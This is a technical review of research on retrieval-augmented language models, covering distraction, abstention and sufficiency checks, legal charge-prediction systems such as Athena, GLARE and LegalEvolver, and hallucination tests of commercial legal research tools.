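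In Yeh and Li's tests, retrieval raised the success rate on hard factual questions from zero to at least 62%, which is a large gain. Some of the remaining failures may be due to the passages, because Yeh and Li counted a passage as relevant even if it held only part of the needed information. They nevertheless conclude that retrieval has limited impact on hard questions, partly because a relevant passage changed the model's internal state very little. In the later layers, the values that the network computes at the end of the prompt moved back towards those it computed without any document.

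They also added three distracting passages, which resembled the question but did not help answer it. This lowered Gemma's accuracy on hard trivia questions from 65.2% to 57.1%. Adding three random passages from searches for other questions instead lowered it to 60.2%. The passages that looked relevant did somewhat more damage, and legal searches return many passages of that kind.

Irrelevant text can also make a model abstain too readily. When Gemma received one random passage with each trivia question it had answered correctly on its own, it abstained on 97.6% of them. The base version, which had only been through pre-training, still answered 89.4% correctly. A bad search can therefore keep a user from getting an answer that the model would otherwise have given.

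### When retrieval doesn't help

Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, ran one of the broadest tests of retrieval in medicine. They used five open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and ten sets of questions, from medical exams to patients' posts on Reddit. Four search methods (BM25, TF-IDF, the biomedical embedding model MedCPT, and a hybrid of BM25 and MedCPT) each searched four collections:

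- 16.2 million PubMed abstracts
- about 126,000 passages from medical textbooks
- 1.2 million entries from Yahoo Answers
- about 112,000 exchanges between patients and doctors on the website HealthCareMagic

Each model answered with the top five documents and again with none. Seven question sets had written answers, and the other three were multiple-choice. The main score for written answers was ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. The table gives averages over the question sets and search methods.

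| Model | Written answers: no retrieval | Best collection | Multiple choice: no retrieval | Worst to best collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 13.6 | 14.4 | 75.7% | 68.6–72.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.1 | 14.2 | 82.8% | 77.3–80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.9 | 13.6 | 83.3% | 79.7–81.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.2 | 14.7 | 86.4% | 82.3–86.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.6 | 13.9 | 85.6% | 84.0–84.9% |

Nourbakhsh and colleagues summarise the gains from retrieval as typically within 1 to 2 points. This overstates the benefit on the multiple-choice questions, where four of the five models did worse with every collection and Mistral lost up to 7 points. The one clear gain came where the collection matched the questions. On BioASQ, a set of expert questions based on PubMed articles, retrieving PubMed abstracts raised Llama-3.1-8B's ROUGE-L score from 21.7 to 27.4.

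They also conclude that the choice of model matters much more than the choice of search method or collection. That holds for multiple choice, but on written answers the five models' scores without retrieval differ by only 1.3 points, about as much as the 1.2 points that retrieval added for Llama-3.1-8B.

The averages alone can't show that the models failed to use the evidence. A model that already answers 80% of exam questions correctly has little to gain from documents, and the five documents may not have contained what it lacked. Two smaller tests address this. Nourbakhsh and colleagues took 100 questions from PubMedQA, which asks for a yes, no or maybe about a research finding. They chose questions for which, according to a language model acting as judge, every search method had found enough information. They then mixed 20 unrelated documents into the results. With BM25, accuracy was as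 follows:

| Model | No retrieval | Relevant passages | Relevant passages plus 20 unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 58% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41% | 66% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 51% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38% | 35% | 25% |

The two large models had the same passages, but Llama's score rose by 25 points while Qwen's fell by 3. With 100 questions, the margin of error on each score is about 10 points, so Llama's gain is convincing, but Qwen's loss could be chance. This is the best evidence in the paper that a model can have the information it needs and not use it.

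The drop with unrelated documents is harder to interpret. Choosing at random among three answers would be right about 33% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B scored 26%. Losing track of the evidence would not by itself push a model below chance, so it may have defaulted to "maybe" or failed to give a usable answer. The extra documents also made the prompt longer, which can lower accuracy even without distraction. Newer models may handle unrelated documents better. When Yeh and Li gave newer models all 20 documents from a search, unfiltered, Gemma's accuracy on hard trivia questions fell only from 65.2% to 61.5%, though the Llama 4 model's fell from 62.8% to 43.8%.

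The study included no frontier models, retrieved a fixed number of documents for its main results, and did not rerank or filter them. ROUGE-L penalises correct answers worded differently from the reference, and none of the scores measure whether an answer came from the documents. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure how models use evidence, so their diagnosis that models use it poorly remains only a plausible explanation of the average scores.

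### The opposite diagnosis

Banerjee and colleagues attribute the failures to the search. They used questions about a set of 609 news articles. Each question required two to four facts from different articles. The top ten passages contained at least one of the needed facts for 82% of 2,255 questions, but they contained all of them for only 19%. On a sample of 50 questions, they then compared ten retrieved passages with a long prompt that included every needed article and 20 others.

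| Model | Ten retrieved passages | All needed articles plus 20 others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 78% |

These models could evidently use the facts when they had them. The comparison favours the long prompt, though, because someone had already picked out the right articles, while the search had to find them among all 609. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not test hybrid search or reranking. The models also did not always need all the facts to answer correctly. In the sample, the ten passages contained all the needed facts for only 28% of questions, yet GPT-5 answered 60% correctly.

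A fairer comparison used questions about scientific papers, with the same 11 papers available to both methods. On 38 questions that the papers answered, five frontier models scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the full papers than with three paragraphs from the better of two retrieval systems. The advantage reversed on 12 questions that the papers did not answer. GPT-5.5 got one of them right with the full papers and four with retrieved paragraphs. Twelve questions are very few, but newer, larger models evidently answer without evidence too.

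Even with all the news articles it needed, GPT-5 gave the right answer and cited every required line on only 28% of questions. The scoring was strict, since a model could fail by citing a different sentence that supported the same fact. Still, a lawyer who has to check the answer needs complete citations, and better search won't fix a model's failure to cite all the relevant lines in articles it already has.

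The two studies differ in almost everything that affects the diagnosis:

| | Nourbakhsh and colleagues | Banerjee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Medical, many of them answerable from memory | News, needing facts from several articles |
| Models | Open models from 2024 | Mostly frontier models from 2025 and 2026 |
| Retrieval compared with | No documents | A prompt containing all the needed articles |
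| Main measure | Word overlap or multiple choice | Correct short answer, with or without full citations |

Testing the same models on the same questions under four conditions would reconcile them. Let A₀ be accuracy with no passages, Aₙ with only the needed passages, A_d with the needed passages plus distracting ones, and Aₛ with whatever the search returns. Then

Aₛ − A₀ = (Aₙ − A₀) − (Aₙ − A_d) − (A_d − Aₛ)

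The left side is what retrieval adds in practice. The right side splits this into the gain from perfect evidence, the loss to distraction and the loss to imperfect search. Banerjee and colleagues' news comparison roughly measures the loss to imperfect search but does not measure A₀. Nourbakhsh and colleagues measured A₀ and Aₛ for all their questions, but something close to the other two for only 100. Both diagnoses could be correct for their own systems, because a strong model on questions that need several documents loses most to imperfect search, while a weaker one may fail to use a good passage.

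### Remedies that leave the model frozen

**Filtering** removes unhelpful passages before the model answers. Yeh and Li's results suggest how much a perfect filter could help. On hard trivia questions, replacing 20 unfiltered documents with one relevant passage raised the Llama 4 model's accuracy by 19 points and Gemma's by 4, but lowered Qwen3-Next's by 3.5. Yeh and Li used the right answers to help identify the relevant passages, and a filter in real use would not have those answers. Passages that look more relevant can also lead models to give answers they can't support. When Thakur and colleagues added query rewriting and reranking to their search, all 12 models they tested became less likely to report that they lacked an answer.

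Asking a model to cite its evidence while answering raised accuracy for some models and lowered it for others. In Banerjee and colleagues' sample of news questions with full articles, asking for line numbers along with the answer raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 68% to 82%. With ten retrieved passages, Sonnet rose from 36% to 48%, while GPT-5's and Gemini's accuracy did not change. On a larger sample with full articles, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 75% to 54% and the smaller Nemotron model from 75.5% to 48.2%. Citing seems to be an extra task that some models can't combine with answering. Having the model copy out the evidence first and then answer from a new, short prompt separates the two tasks, and this helped small models on long texts.

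**A sufficiency check** asks whether the passages contain enough information. Joren and colleagues combined this judgment with the model's own estimate of its confidence. If s is 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise, and c is the confidence, a small statistical model estimates the probability of a wrong answer as

p(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁c + β₂s))

The three β values are fitted to answers known to be right or wrong, and the system abstains when p is above a chosen threshold. A hospital could set a low threshold and accept more abstentions. On one question set, when Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions, the combination raised accuracy on those answers by more than 5 points compared with confidence alone. It added nothing for Gemma on the hardest set, because the model was wrong so often that confidence already captured most of what could be predicted.

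The check can also trigger another search. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that does this. In one example, a doctor asks for a patient's discharge medicines, diet and allergic reactions, the first search finds nothing on allergies, and the system searches again for "rashes". Google reports that the system answered 90.1% of 824 general-knowledge questions correctly, but this result reflects planning and query rewriting as well as the check.

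That test does not show what happens when the records don't mention allergies, which is different from the patient having none. In Thakur and colleagues' experiment, letting models judge their passages and search again barely improved accuracy and cut correct abstentions by 10 points. The experiment can't separate the effect of repeated judgment from the effect of the extra passages, but a medical system with this feature should still be tested on questions that its records can't answer.

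**Permission to abstain** is the cheapest remedy, since it takes one sentence in the prompt. Setiawan compared it with more elaborate instructions and checks, averaging over three small models and two sets of questions:

| Method | Answered despite a false passage | Answered with good passages |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Permission to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
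| Abstain if the answer differs from the model's answer without passages | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the model's answer without passages | 14.0% | 54.7% |

Permission to abstain removed 378 answers to questions with good passages. Of those answers, 54% had been wrong and 46% right. Larger models can also abstain needlessly. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Qwen3-235B abstained on 12% of questions for which it had enough information.

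The last two methods in the table compare the retrieved evidence with the model's own answer without it. They block most false passages, but they also discard between a third and a half of the correct answers that permission alone would have kept. They also work against the purpose of retrieval. If a legislature changes a deadline from thirty days to fourteen and the model remembers thirty, a conflict check would reject the new statute. The check also can't help when the model's memory contains the same error as the passage. Setiawan suggests comparing the answer with other passages or a second, independent search, but tests neither.

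## A worked case: choosing the criminal charge

In October 2024, Xiao Peng and Liang Chen published Athena, a retrieval system that predicts the charge in Chinese criminal cases. They used OpenAI's GPT models, without fine-tuning, to generate the answers. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, the one discussed here, so its scores are out of date. But Athena is simple enough to show where each of the five premises holds or fails, and two later systems worked on problems it left open.

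### The task and the data

In legal judgment prediction, a program reads the facts of a case and predicts what the court decided. The full task covers the articles of law, the charge and the prison term, but Athena predicts only the charge. Peng and Chen tested it on 256 cases from CAIL2018, a public dataset built from published Chinese judgments. An answer is correct if it matches the court's charge.

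This is easier than a prosecutor's decision. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Fact Prediction*, point out that such tests usually supply facts that a judge has already established from the evidence, and that these facts are often unavailable early in a case. In Chinese law, force distinguishes robbery from the separate offence of snatching, so a prosecutor may have to decide whether a hard tug at a handbag counts as force. If the judge's summary already describes the tug as violence, the judge has made the hardest part of that decision. Athena also assigns a charge to every case, without determining whether the facts amount to a crime.

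### From the facts to a list of charges

Athena's knowledge base has one entry for each charge. A charge's name alone is too short to match well against a long account of events, so a language model added a description of the charge and an example case to each entry. This is query rewriting applied to the knowledge base. For each new case, semantic search retrieved the k charges closest to the facts. GPT-4o then received the facts and these candidates in a prompt and predicted the charge.

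Suppose a man cuts forty metres of live cable from a village power line at night and sells the copper. The entry for theft might rank first, because its example also describes someone taking goods and selling them. The entry for sabotaging electric power equipment might rank third. With k at 1, the prompt would include only the theft entry. Raising k to 4 would add the sabotage entry, so GPT-4o could consider whether cutting the line endangered the public.

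Peng and Chen found that rewriting improved the hit rate. Better ranking matters most when k is small. With 32 candidates, the hit rate was already 99%, which left almost nothing to improve.

### What retrieval added

The hit rate at k = 1 was 70%. A program with no language model, which simply answered with the top-ranked charge, would therefore have been right about 70% of the time. That gives a useful baseline for GPT-4o's results:

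| Method | Correct | Approximate number of cases out of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked charge, no language model | 70% | 179 |
| GPT-4o, no candidates | 81% | 207 |
| GPT-4o, 1 candidate | 76% | 195 |
| GPT-4o, 4 candidates | 92% | 236 |
| GPT-4o, 32 candidates | 95% | 243 |

The search and the model evidently made different mistakes, because together they did much better than either did alone.

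Peng and Chen also compared Athena with other prompting methods. One was legal syllogism prompting, in which Jiang and Yang (2023) had a model state the law, then the facts, then the judgment that follows. Athena did better than the earlier methods, but its prompt was worded differently from theirs, so retrieval may not explain the whole difference. The row with no candidates is a better comparison because it uses Athena's own prompt without the list. Compared with that row, retrieving 32 candidates added 14 points, or about 36 cases.

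A gain of that size is very unlikely to be chance. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n cases is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For 95% on 256 cases, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 256), or about 1.4 points. For 81%, it is about 2.5 points. If the two results came from separate samples, the standard error of their difference would be about 2.8 points, and the 14-point gain would be about five times that.

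The 3-point difference between 4 and 32 candidates, about eight cases, is less certain. Its standard error is about 2.2 points on the same assumption. Peng and Chen also saw signs of the "lost in the middle" effect when they varied k, but with 256 cases, a difference of two or three points between settings is weak evidence for it. The 95% is their best score after tuning the system, so it is probably a little higher than the system would score on new cases.

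### One wrong candidate

GPT-4o did worse with one candidate charge than with none. The search had missed the correct charge in 30% of cases, or about 77, so the only charge in those prompts was wrong. Seeing the right charge is unlikely to have hurt GPT-4o often, so most of the new errors probably came from these 77 cases. In the cable example, listing only theft in the prompt seems to confirm the most obvious reading of the facts.

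The fall of 5 points, or about 13 cases, could by itself be partly chance, but it fits the evidence that models tend to follow the documents they receive. GPT-4o did not always follow them. It was right in 76% of cases, while the search was right in only 70%, so it must have rejected the wrong candidate and named the correct charge in at least about 15 of the 77 cases where the search was wrong.

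Errors at k = 32 had a different cause. GPT-4o got about 13 cases wrong, but the correct charge was missing from the list in only about 3 of them. In the other 10 or so, the prompt included the correct charge and its description and GPT-4o still chose another, so even a perfect search would have left most of the errors in place.

### A question with the answers supplied

Athena's knowledge base lists the possible answers, so retrieval can turn an open question into a choice from a list, which it can't do for most legal research. Shui, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied this effect with five models and 560 Chinese cases covering 112 charges. They gave the models candidate charges, similar past cases with their charges, or both. Each kind of help raised accuracy overall. Two fixed cases unrelated to the question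 hardly helped, so the gain did not come from showing the models what an answer should look like.

Shui and colleagues conclude that the candidates help a model recall legal knowledge it already has. That explanation fits Athena well, because GPT-4o chose the right charge in 81% of cases unaided and a language model wrote the descriptions in the knowledge base. Those descriptions may have led GPT-4o to an offence it would otherwise have missed, but they are unlikely to contain law that no model had learned. The 14-point gain is therefore good evidence that retrieval improved the answers, but much weaker evidence for the first premise, that the errors came from missing knowledge.

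A list also helps the model give the charge its official name. In the cable case, a model may identify the right offence but call it "damaging power facilities" and be marked wrong because the official name is different. Shui and colleagues reduced this problem by matching each answer to the most similar official charge.

Putting the names of all the charges in the prompt, with no retrieval, would have shown how much of Athena's gain came from the search. Shui and colleagues considered a list of hundreds of charges impractical in 2023, but later versions of the dataset have about 200 charges, and a list of that length fits easily in current context windows. If the full list worked as well as 32 retrieved candidates, the search would be unnecessary for this task.

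Adding a language model to a good search can lower accuracy. Shui and colleagues took the 17 past cases most similar to each new one and chose their most common charge, without using a language model. This was right 57.7% of the time. They then simulated better and better searches and gave ChatGPT the top case. Its accuracy rose with the quality of the search, but more slowly, and once the search was good enough, copying the retrieved case's charge worked better than using ChatGPT. In Athena, by contrast, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than the search's first choice.

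### The cases Athena got wrong

Many of the difficult cases involved similar charges. Peng and Chen's examples include arson versus negligently causing a fire, embezzlement by an employee versus corruption, and "picking quarrels" versus gathering a crowd to disturb social order. The two fire offences can involve the same damage but differ in whether the defendant intended it. Embezzlement becomes corruption when the person taking the money holds a public position. In a long account of missing funds, the only sign of that position may be one phrase about the defendant's employer, which will have little effect on an embedding of the whole text.

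Other cases involved more than one offence. A person who picks a quarrel may also injure someone, and a thief who takes live cable also sabotages the power supply. Even when the search correctly returns both charges, the model must still decide whether one offence absorbs the other or the court should convict on both. Separate descriptions of the offences don't explain how to decide.

Performance was also uneven across charges, which Peng and Chen link to the skewed distribution of the data. A few offences, such as theft, account for a large share of criminal cases, while others rarely reach court. A rare charge may appear once or not at all in a sample of 256, so an overall accuracy of 95% is very weak evidence of performance on that charge.

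Peng and Chen acknowledge that Athena "still suffers from a lack of legal expertise", both in matching cases to charges and in deciding between them. They suggest having legal experts help distinguish similar charges. They also propose improving query rewriting, letting the model reflect on its answer in several steps, and having it explain why it rejected the other candidate charges.

### GLARE: retrieving reasons as well as charges

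Yang, Deng and Dou (2025), in *GLARE*, pursued the last two of these ideas. Their system, published in August 2025, also leaves the answering model's weights unchanged. The model first proposes some charges, and it can then call on three sources of help:

- **More candidates.** For each proposed charge, the system adds similar charges from the same chapter of the criminal code and from other chapters, along with charges that often appear beside it in real cases.
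- **Past cases with reasons.** It retrieves five similar cases. A language model has already written an explanation for each, covering why the court's charge fits and why the similar ones don't.
- **Web search.** When the model notices a gap in its knowledge, such as the threshold for an offence, it searches official legal sources for that point.

The past cases came from the datasets' training data, which for CAIL2018 contained 100,531 cases labelled with their charges. So although GLARE needs no fine-tuning, it still depends on a large amount of labelled data. The language model, not the courts, wrote the explanations. It had the correct charge when it wrote them, so it could produce a plausible reason even where the court's reason was different.

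Yang, Deng and Dou tested the system on 1,000 CAIL2018 cases, sampled evenly across charges so that common offences would not dominate. They also reported separate results for difficult charges, which are either rare (fewer than 100 cases) or easily confused, such as robbery and snatching. The table shows charge accuracy for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. The last column comes from CMDL, a dataset of cases with several defendants.

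| Help given to QwQ-32B | All charges | Difficult charges | Difficult charges, several defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 78.4% | 67.9% |
| Five past cases with their charges | 89.4% | 84.6% | 72.8% |
| GLARE | 89.7% | 90.7% | 76.0% |

Across all charges, GLARE beat plain retrieval of past cases by 0.3 points, or three cases in 1,000. Its advantage was larger on difficult charges, at 6.1 points in single-defendant cases and 3.2 in cases with several defendants. Those results combine rare charges with easily confused ones, so they don't show how much of the gain came from telling similar offences apart.

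It is odd that GLARE scored higher on the difficult charges than on all charges. A second measure, macro-F1, gives a less flattering picture. For each charge, let P be the share of the system's uses of the charge that were correct, and R the share of the cases with that charge that the system found. Then

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

and macro-F1 is the average over all charges, with each counting equally. GLARE's macro-F1 was 88.6 for all charges and 75.7 for the difficult ones, compared with 57.0 on the difficult ones for QwQ-32B alone. So retrieval helped a great deal with these charges, but performance remained uneven among them.

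Removing one component at a time shows that the overall gain depended on the past cases. Without them, accuracy on all charges fell to 80.0%, which is lower than QwQ-32B achieved with no help. Without either the extra candidates or the web search, it was 89.6%, practically the same as for the full system. This model evidently needed examples of how courts had treated similar facts, and longer lists of charges and legal texts from the web were not enough. On most charges, the outcomes alone worked almost as well as the written reasons.

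### LegalEvolver: training the model to search

*LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, November 2026), a later paper from the same group at Renmin University of China, turns to the queries. It gives the example of a defendant who borrows someone's phone and runs off with it. A model that treats this as possible fraud may search for "elements of the crime of fraud" and get an accurate definition that doesn't settle the case. A useful query would be about whether the victim meant to give up the phone or only to lend it, because that separates fraud from theft. To produce that query, the model must already have identified the victim's intent as the fact that matters.

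LegalEvolver trains this skill into the model's weights, so it falls outside retrieval without fine-tuning. The model, Qwen3-8B, can search four collections: law articles, past cases, judicial interpretations and sentencing guidelines. Yang, Tan and colleagues had it attempt each training case several times and rewrote some of its queries to make them more specific, add decisive facts or redirect mistaken searches. They then fine-tuned it on the attempts that got the articles, charge and prison term all correct.

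The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's own high-scoring answers more likely. A strong language model compared better and worse attempts at the same case and derived criteria for a good query. The reward combined the correctness of the final judgment, the format of the output and the queries' average score on these criteria. After each round, the researchers revised the criteria using the improved model's new attempts, since its remaining mistakes had become subtler.

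They compared the result with other methods on 1,000 CAIL2018 cases, using Qwen3-8B throughout:

| Method | Weights trained? | Charge correct | Prison term correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | No | 56.9% | 8.7% |
| Search tools without further guidance | No | 58.2% | 10.2% |
| GLARE | No | 76.1% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning on successful attempts | Yes | 76.6% | 20.0% |
| Reinforcement learning without query scores | Yes | 78.2% | 21.2% |
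| LegalEvolver | Yes | 79.4% | 22.1% |

Access to search tools alone added only 1.3 points to charge accuracy. GLARE added 19.2 points without training the model, and LegalEvolver gained only 3.3 points more than GLARE. A well-designed retrieval system with frozen weights thus achieved most of the available gain in choosing the charge. The benefit of scoring individual queries is less certain, because the 1.2 points it added are within the margin of error for 1,000 cases. However, LegalEvolver also came first on all the other accuracy and macro-F1 measures in the comparison.

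GLARE scored 76.1% here, well below its 89.7% in the earlier paper. The smaller model is one likely reason, but the test cases also seem to have been harder, because BERT, a small older model that both papers fine-tuned on labelled cases, fell from 85.8% to 76.4%. The two papers' scores should therefore not be ranked together, or with scores from Athena's 256 cases.

The main results for LegalEvolver include no separate score for confusable charges. The closest evidence comes from three language models that rated sets of queries, partly on whether they considered competing legal interpretations. LegalEvolver ranked first on this, but a model can search for the right distinction and still apply it wrongly.

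### From the charge to the sentence

Prison terms were much harder to predict than charges for every method in that comparison. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, likewise report that existing methods predict charges well but that none predicts prison terms satisfactorily. In their example, a man in Hunan province obtained 50,000 yuan by pretending to own timber. The charge is plainly fraud. The national statute bases the sentence on whether the amount is "large" or "huge" but gives no figures for either. A notice from the provincial high court treats 50,000 yuan as huge, which puts the sentence between three and ten years.

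If a model doesn't know about the notice, a search can supply the rule it lacks. The court also had to decide how much it should count that the defendant had confessed, repaid the victim and obtained the victim's forgiveness. It imposed a three-year sentence, the bottom of the range.

Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, without fine-tuning it, access to statutes, legal books, past cases and sentencing guidelines. On 1,698 recent cases, the model chose the correct sentence range from ten options 29.0% of the time, compared with 22.7% when it reasoned without these sources.

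## Evidence from law and from answers with citations

The fourth premise is that the answer is true and the retrieved passage supports it. Law is a good field for testing this because lawyers have to cite an authority for what they assert, and readers can check the citation. Companies also sell retrieval systems to lawyers and make strong claims about their accuracy, so researchers can test finished products as well as experimental ones.

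### A test of commercial legal research tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three products from the two companies that dominate American legal research. LexisNexis sells Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters sells Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which searches cases and statutes, and Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only practical guides that the company's lawyers maintain. For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4 the same questions without giving it any documents.

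They registered their 202 questions before the test, so they could not select the ones that the tools got wrong:

- **General research (80):** bar exam questions, legal doctrines, and the holdings of cases (what a court decided).
- **Place and time (70):** points on which courts disagree, overturned cases and new developments.
- **False premises (22):** for example, a request for a case in which absorbing sunlight meant for someone's solar panels counted as theft.
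- **Facts about cases (30):** for example, who wrote a particular opinion.

Legal experts graded each answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support a key claim. An accurate answer was correct and had valid citations for its key claims. An incomplete answer either failed to address the question or made correct claims without citing anything. Another grader, working only from the written criteria, agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

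| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column follows from the others. Practical Law's 17% matches Lexis's mostly because Practical Law seldom gave a complete answer.

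GPT-4 hallucinated on a larger share of the questions than any of the products. Westlaw's tool appears to have run on GPT-4, so comparing the two comes close to testing the same model with and without retrieval. The comparisons with GPT-4 probably favor the products, though, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which discourages abstention. Among direct answers, the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4, and much of their advantage came from giving fewer direct answers.

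Westlaw also wrote longer answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis, and a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. If every word carried the same independent risk, Lexis's 21% would rise to

1 − (1 − 0.21)^(350/219) ≈ 31%

at Westlaw's length. That is still well short of Westlaw's 44%, so length explains perhaps half of the gap. It does not explain Practical Law's 46% at all, since that tool's answers averaged only 175 words.

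### Real sources that do not support the answer

Few of the errors resembled the invented cases that have embarrassed lawyers using chatbots. In one answer, Lexis+ AI cited a real case, *Byrd v. State*, for the claim that a Missouri law makes it a crime to sleep on state land without permission. The case discusses that law, but the Missouri Supreme Court's decision struck it down.

The judgment describes the law before rejecting it, so an early passage could support the answer almost word for word. A checker that compared the answer with that passage alone would approve it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, a 2026 position paper, argues that evaluators should instead ask whether the authority licenses the claim, given the jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the proceedings.

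Magesh and colleagues sorted the hallucinated answers by likely cause. An answer could have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply (wrong court, wrong statute, overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned wrongly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
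| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The two main products apparently failed at different points. Lexis's errors came more often from the search. Practical Law had the same weakness. For example, when a bar exam question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Practical Law retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on negligence law. The system would have had to identify the legal issue before it could search for the right law.

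Westlaw more often found useful sources but misread them, an error that better search would not fix. One answer stated that a court had recognised users' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, but the cited passage only described an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game. In other answers, the tool reported the opposite of what a court had held.

The researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved, but not which parts of them reached the model, so their explanations are inferences. The percentages are also based on only about 34 hallucinated answers for Lexis and 67 for Westlaw.

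### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, from May 2024, did not include Westlaw's main research tool. According to LawSites, a legal technology news site, Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used Practical Law for a purpose it was not designed for. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that they had asked three times for access to the Westlaw tool and had not received it. Thomson Reuters then provided access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Practical Law.

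Thomson Reuters responded that its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", Practice Source reported. Jeffrey Pfeifer of LexisNexis told LawSites that his company's analysis had found a much lower hallucination rate. He also said that the researchers had defined hallucination more broadly than the company did, and that a newer version of Lexis+ AI addressed many of the problems.

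The point about customers' use is fair, since Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and do not present their figures as the error rate in everyday work. But a test on hard questions can refute a claim that a product never hallucinates, and lawyers need research tools most when the question is hard. Nobody can reconcile Thomson Reuters' 90% with the study's 42% without seeing the company's questions and grading rules.

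Much of the dispute about hallucination is over what the word means. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", meaning that each link leads to a real document. A Westlaw executive had said that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero", explaining that his team seldom saw a made-up case or statute. Both statements concern only reference failures, such as invented cases, but most of the errors in the study's examples were content failures. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet LexisNexis's definition by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*.

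The tested products are also old. The researchers ran their questions between March and May 2024. Since then, LexisNexis has released Protégé (January 2025) and Thomson Reuters has released a new version of CoCounsel (August 2025). The study's percentages should not be applied to either.

### Later tests of legal tools

*From Process to Evidence*, a 2026 paper on reliance on legal AI, notes that evaluations appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that existing studies measure different tasks. Two later tests illustrate the problem by giving very different impressions of legal AI.

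The favourable study is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which compared three specialist legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers who used no generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions typical of private practice. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited authorities 40% and presentation 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

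When the products gave an answer, the specialist tools and ChatGPT were both about 80% accurate. The specialist tools scored 6 points higher for the authorities they cited, and ChatGPT cited better ones only on questions that needed the most recent information. ChatGPT searched the web by default, so the comparison is mainly between a curated legal database and the web.

These results probably favour the products somewhat. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Vals AI had a customer relationship with at least one participant. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. The questions also specified which jurisdiction to search, removing one common source of error. And the lawyers lost points for short answers that left out parts of the reference answer, even when what they wrote was correct.

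The less favourable test, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), did include the market leaders. It used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the American states to test the Westlaw and Lexis+ AI tools for comparing the law of all fifty states, along with STARA, a research system from the researchers' own university. The correct answers came from a survey that government lawyers spend more than six months compiling. In the table, precision is the share of a system's "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of existing laws that it found.

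| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Best ordinary RAG system in an earlier test | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Westlaw's tool answered "yes" so readily that it did only 8 points better than a program that always says yes. It wrongly said that 20 states may deduct food stamp debts from a person's unemployment benefit, typically citing real statutes on related subjects, such as deductions for child support. Lexis+ AI had the opposite problem and missed 71% of the laws. When the researchers asked it about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of 24 answers changed.

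STARA shows that a different design can do much better. It adds the relevant definitions and cross-references to each provision. A language model then judges every provision that passes a keyword filter, rather than only a short list of the closest passages. This takes much longer, about 16 hours for five questions across all fifty states.

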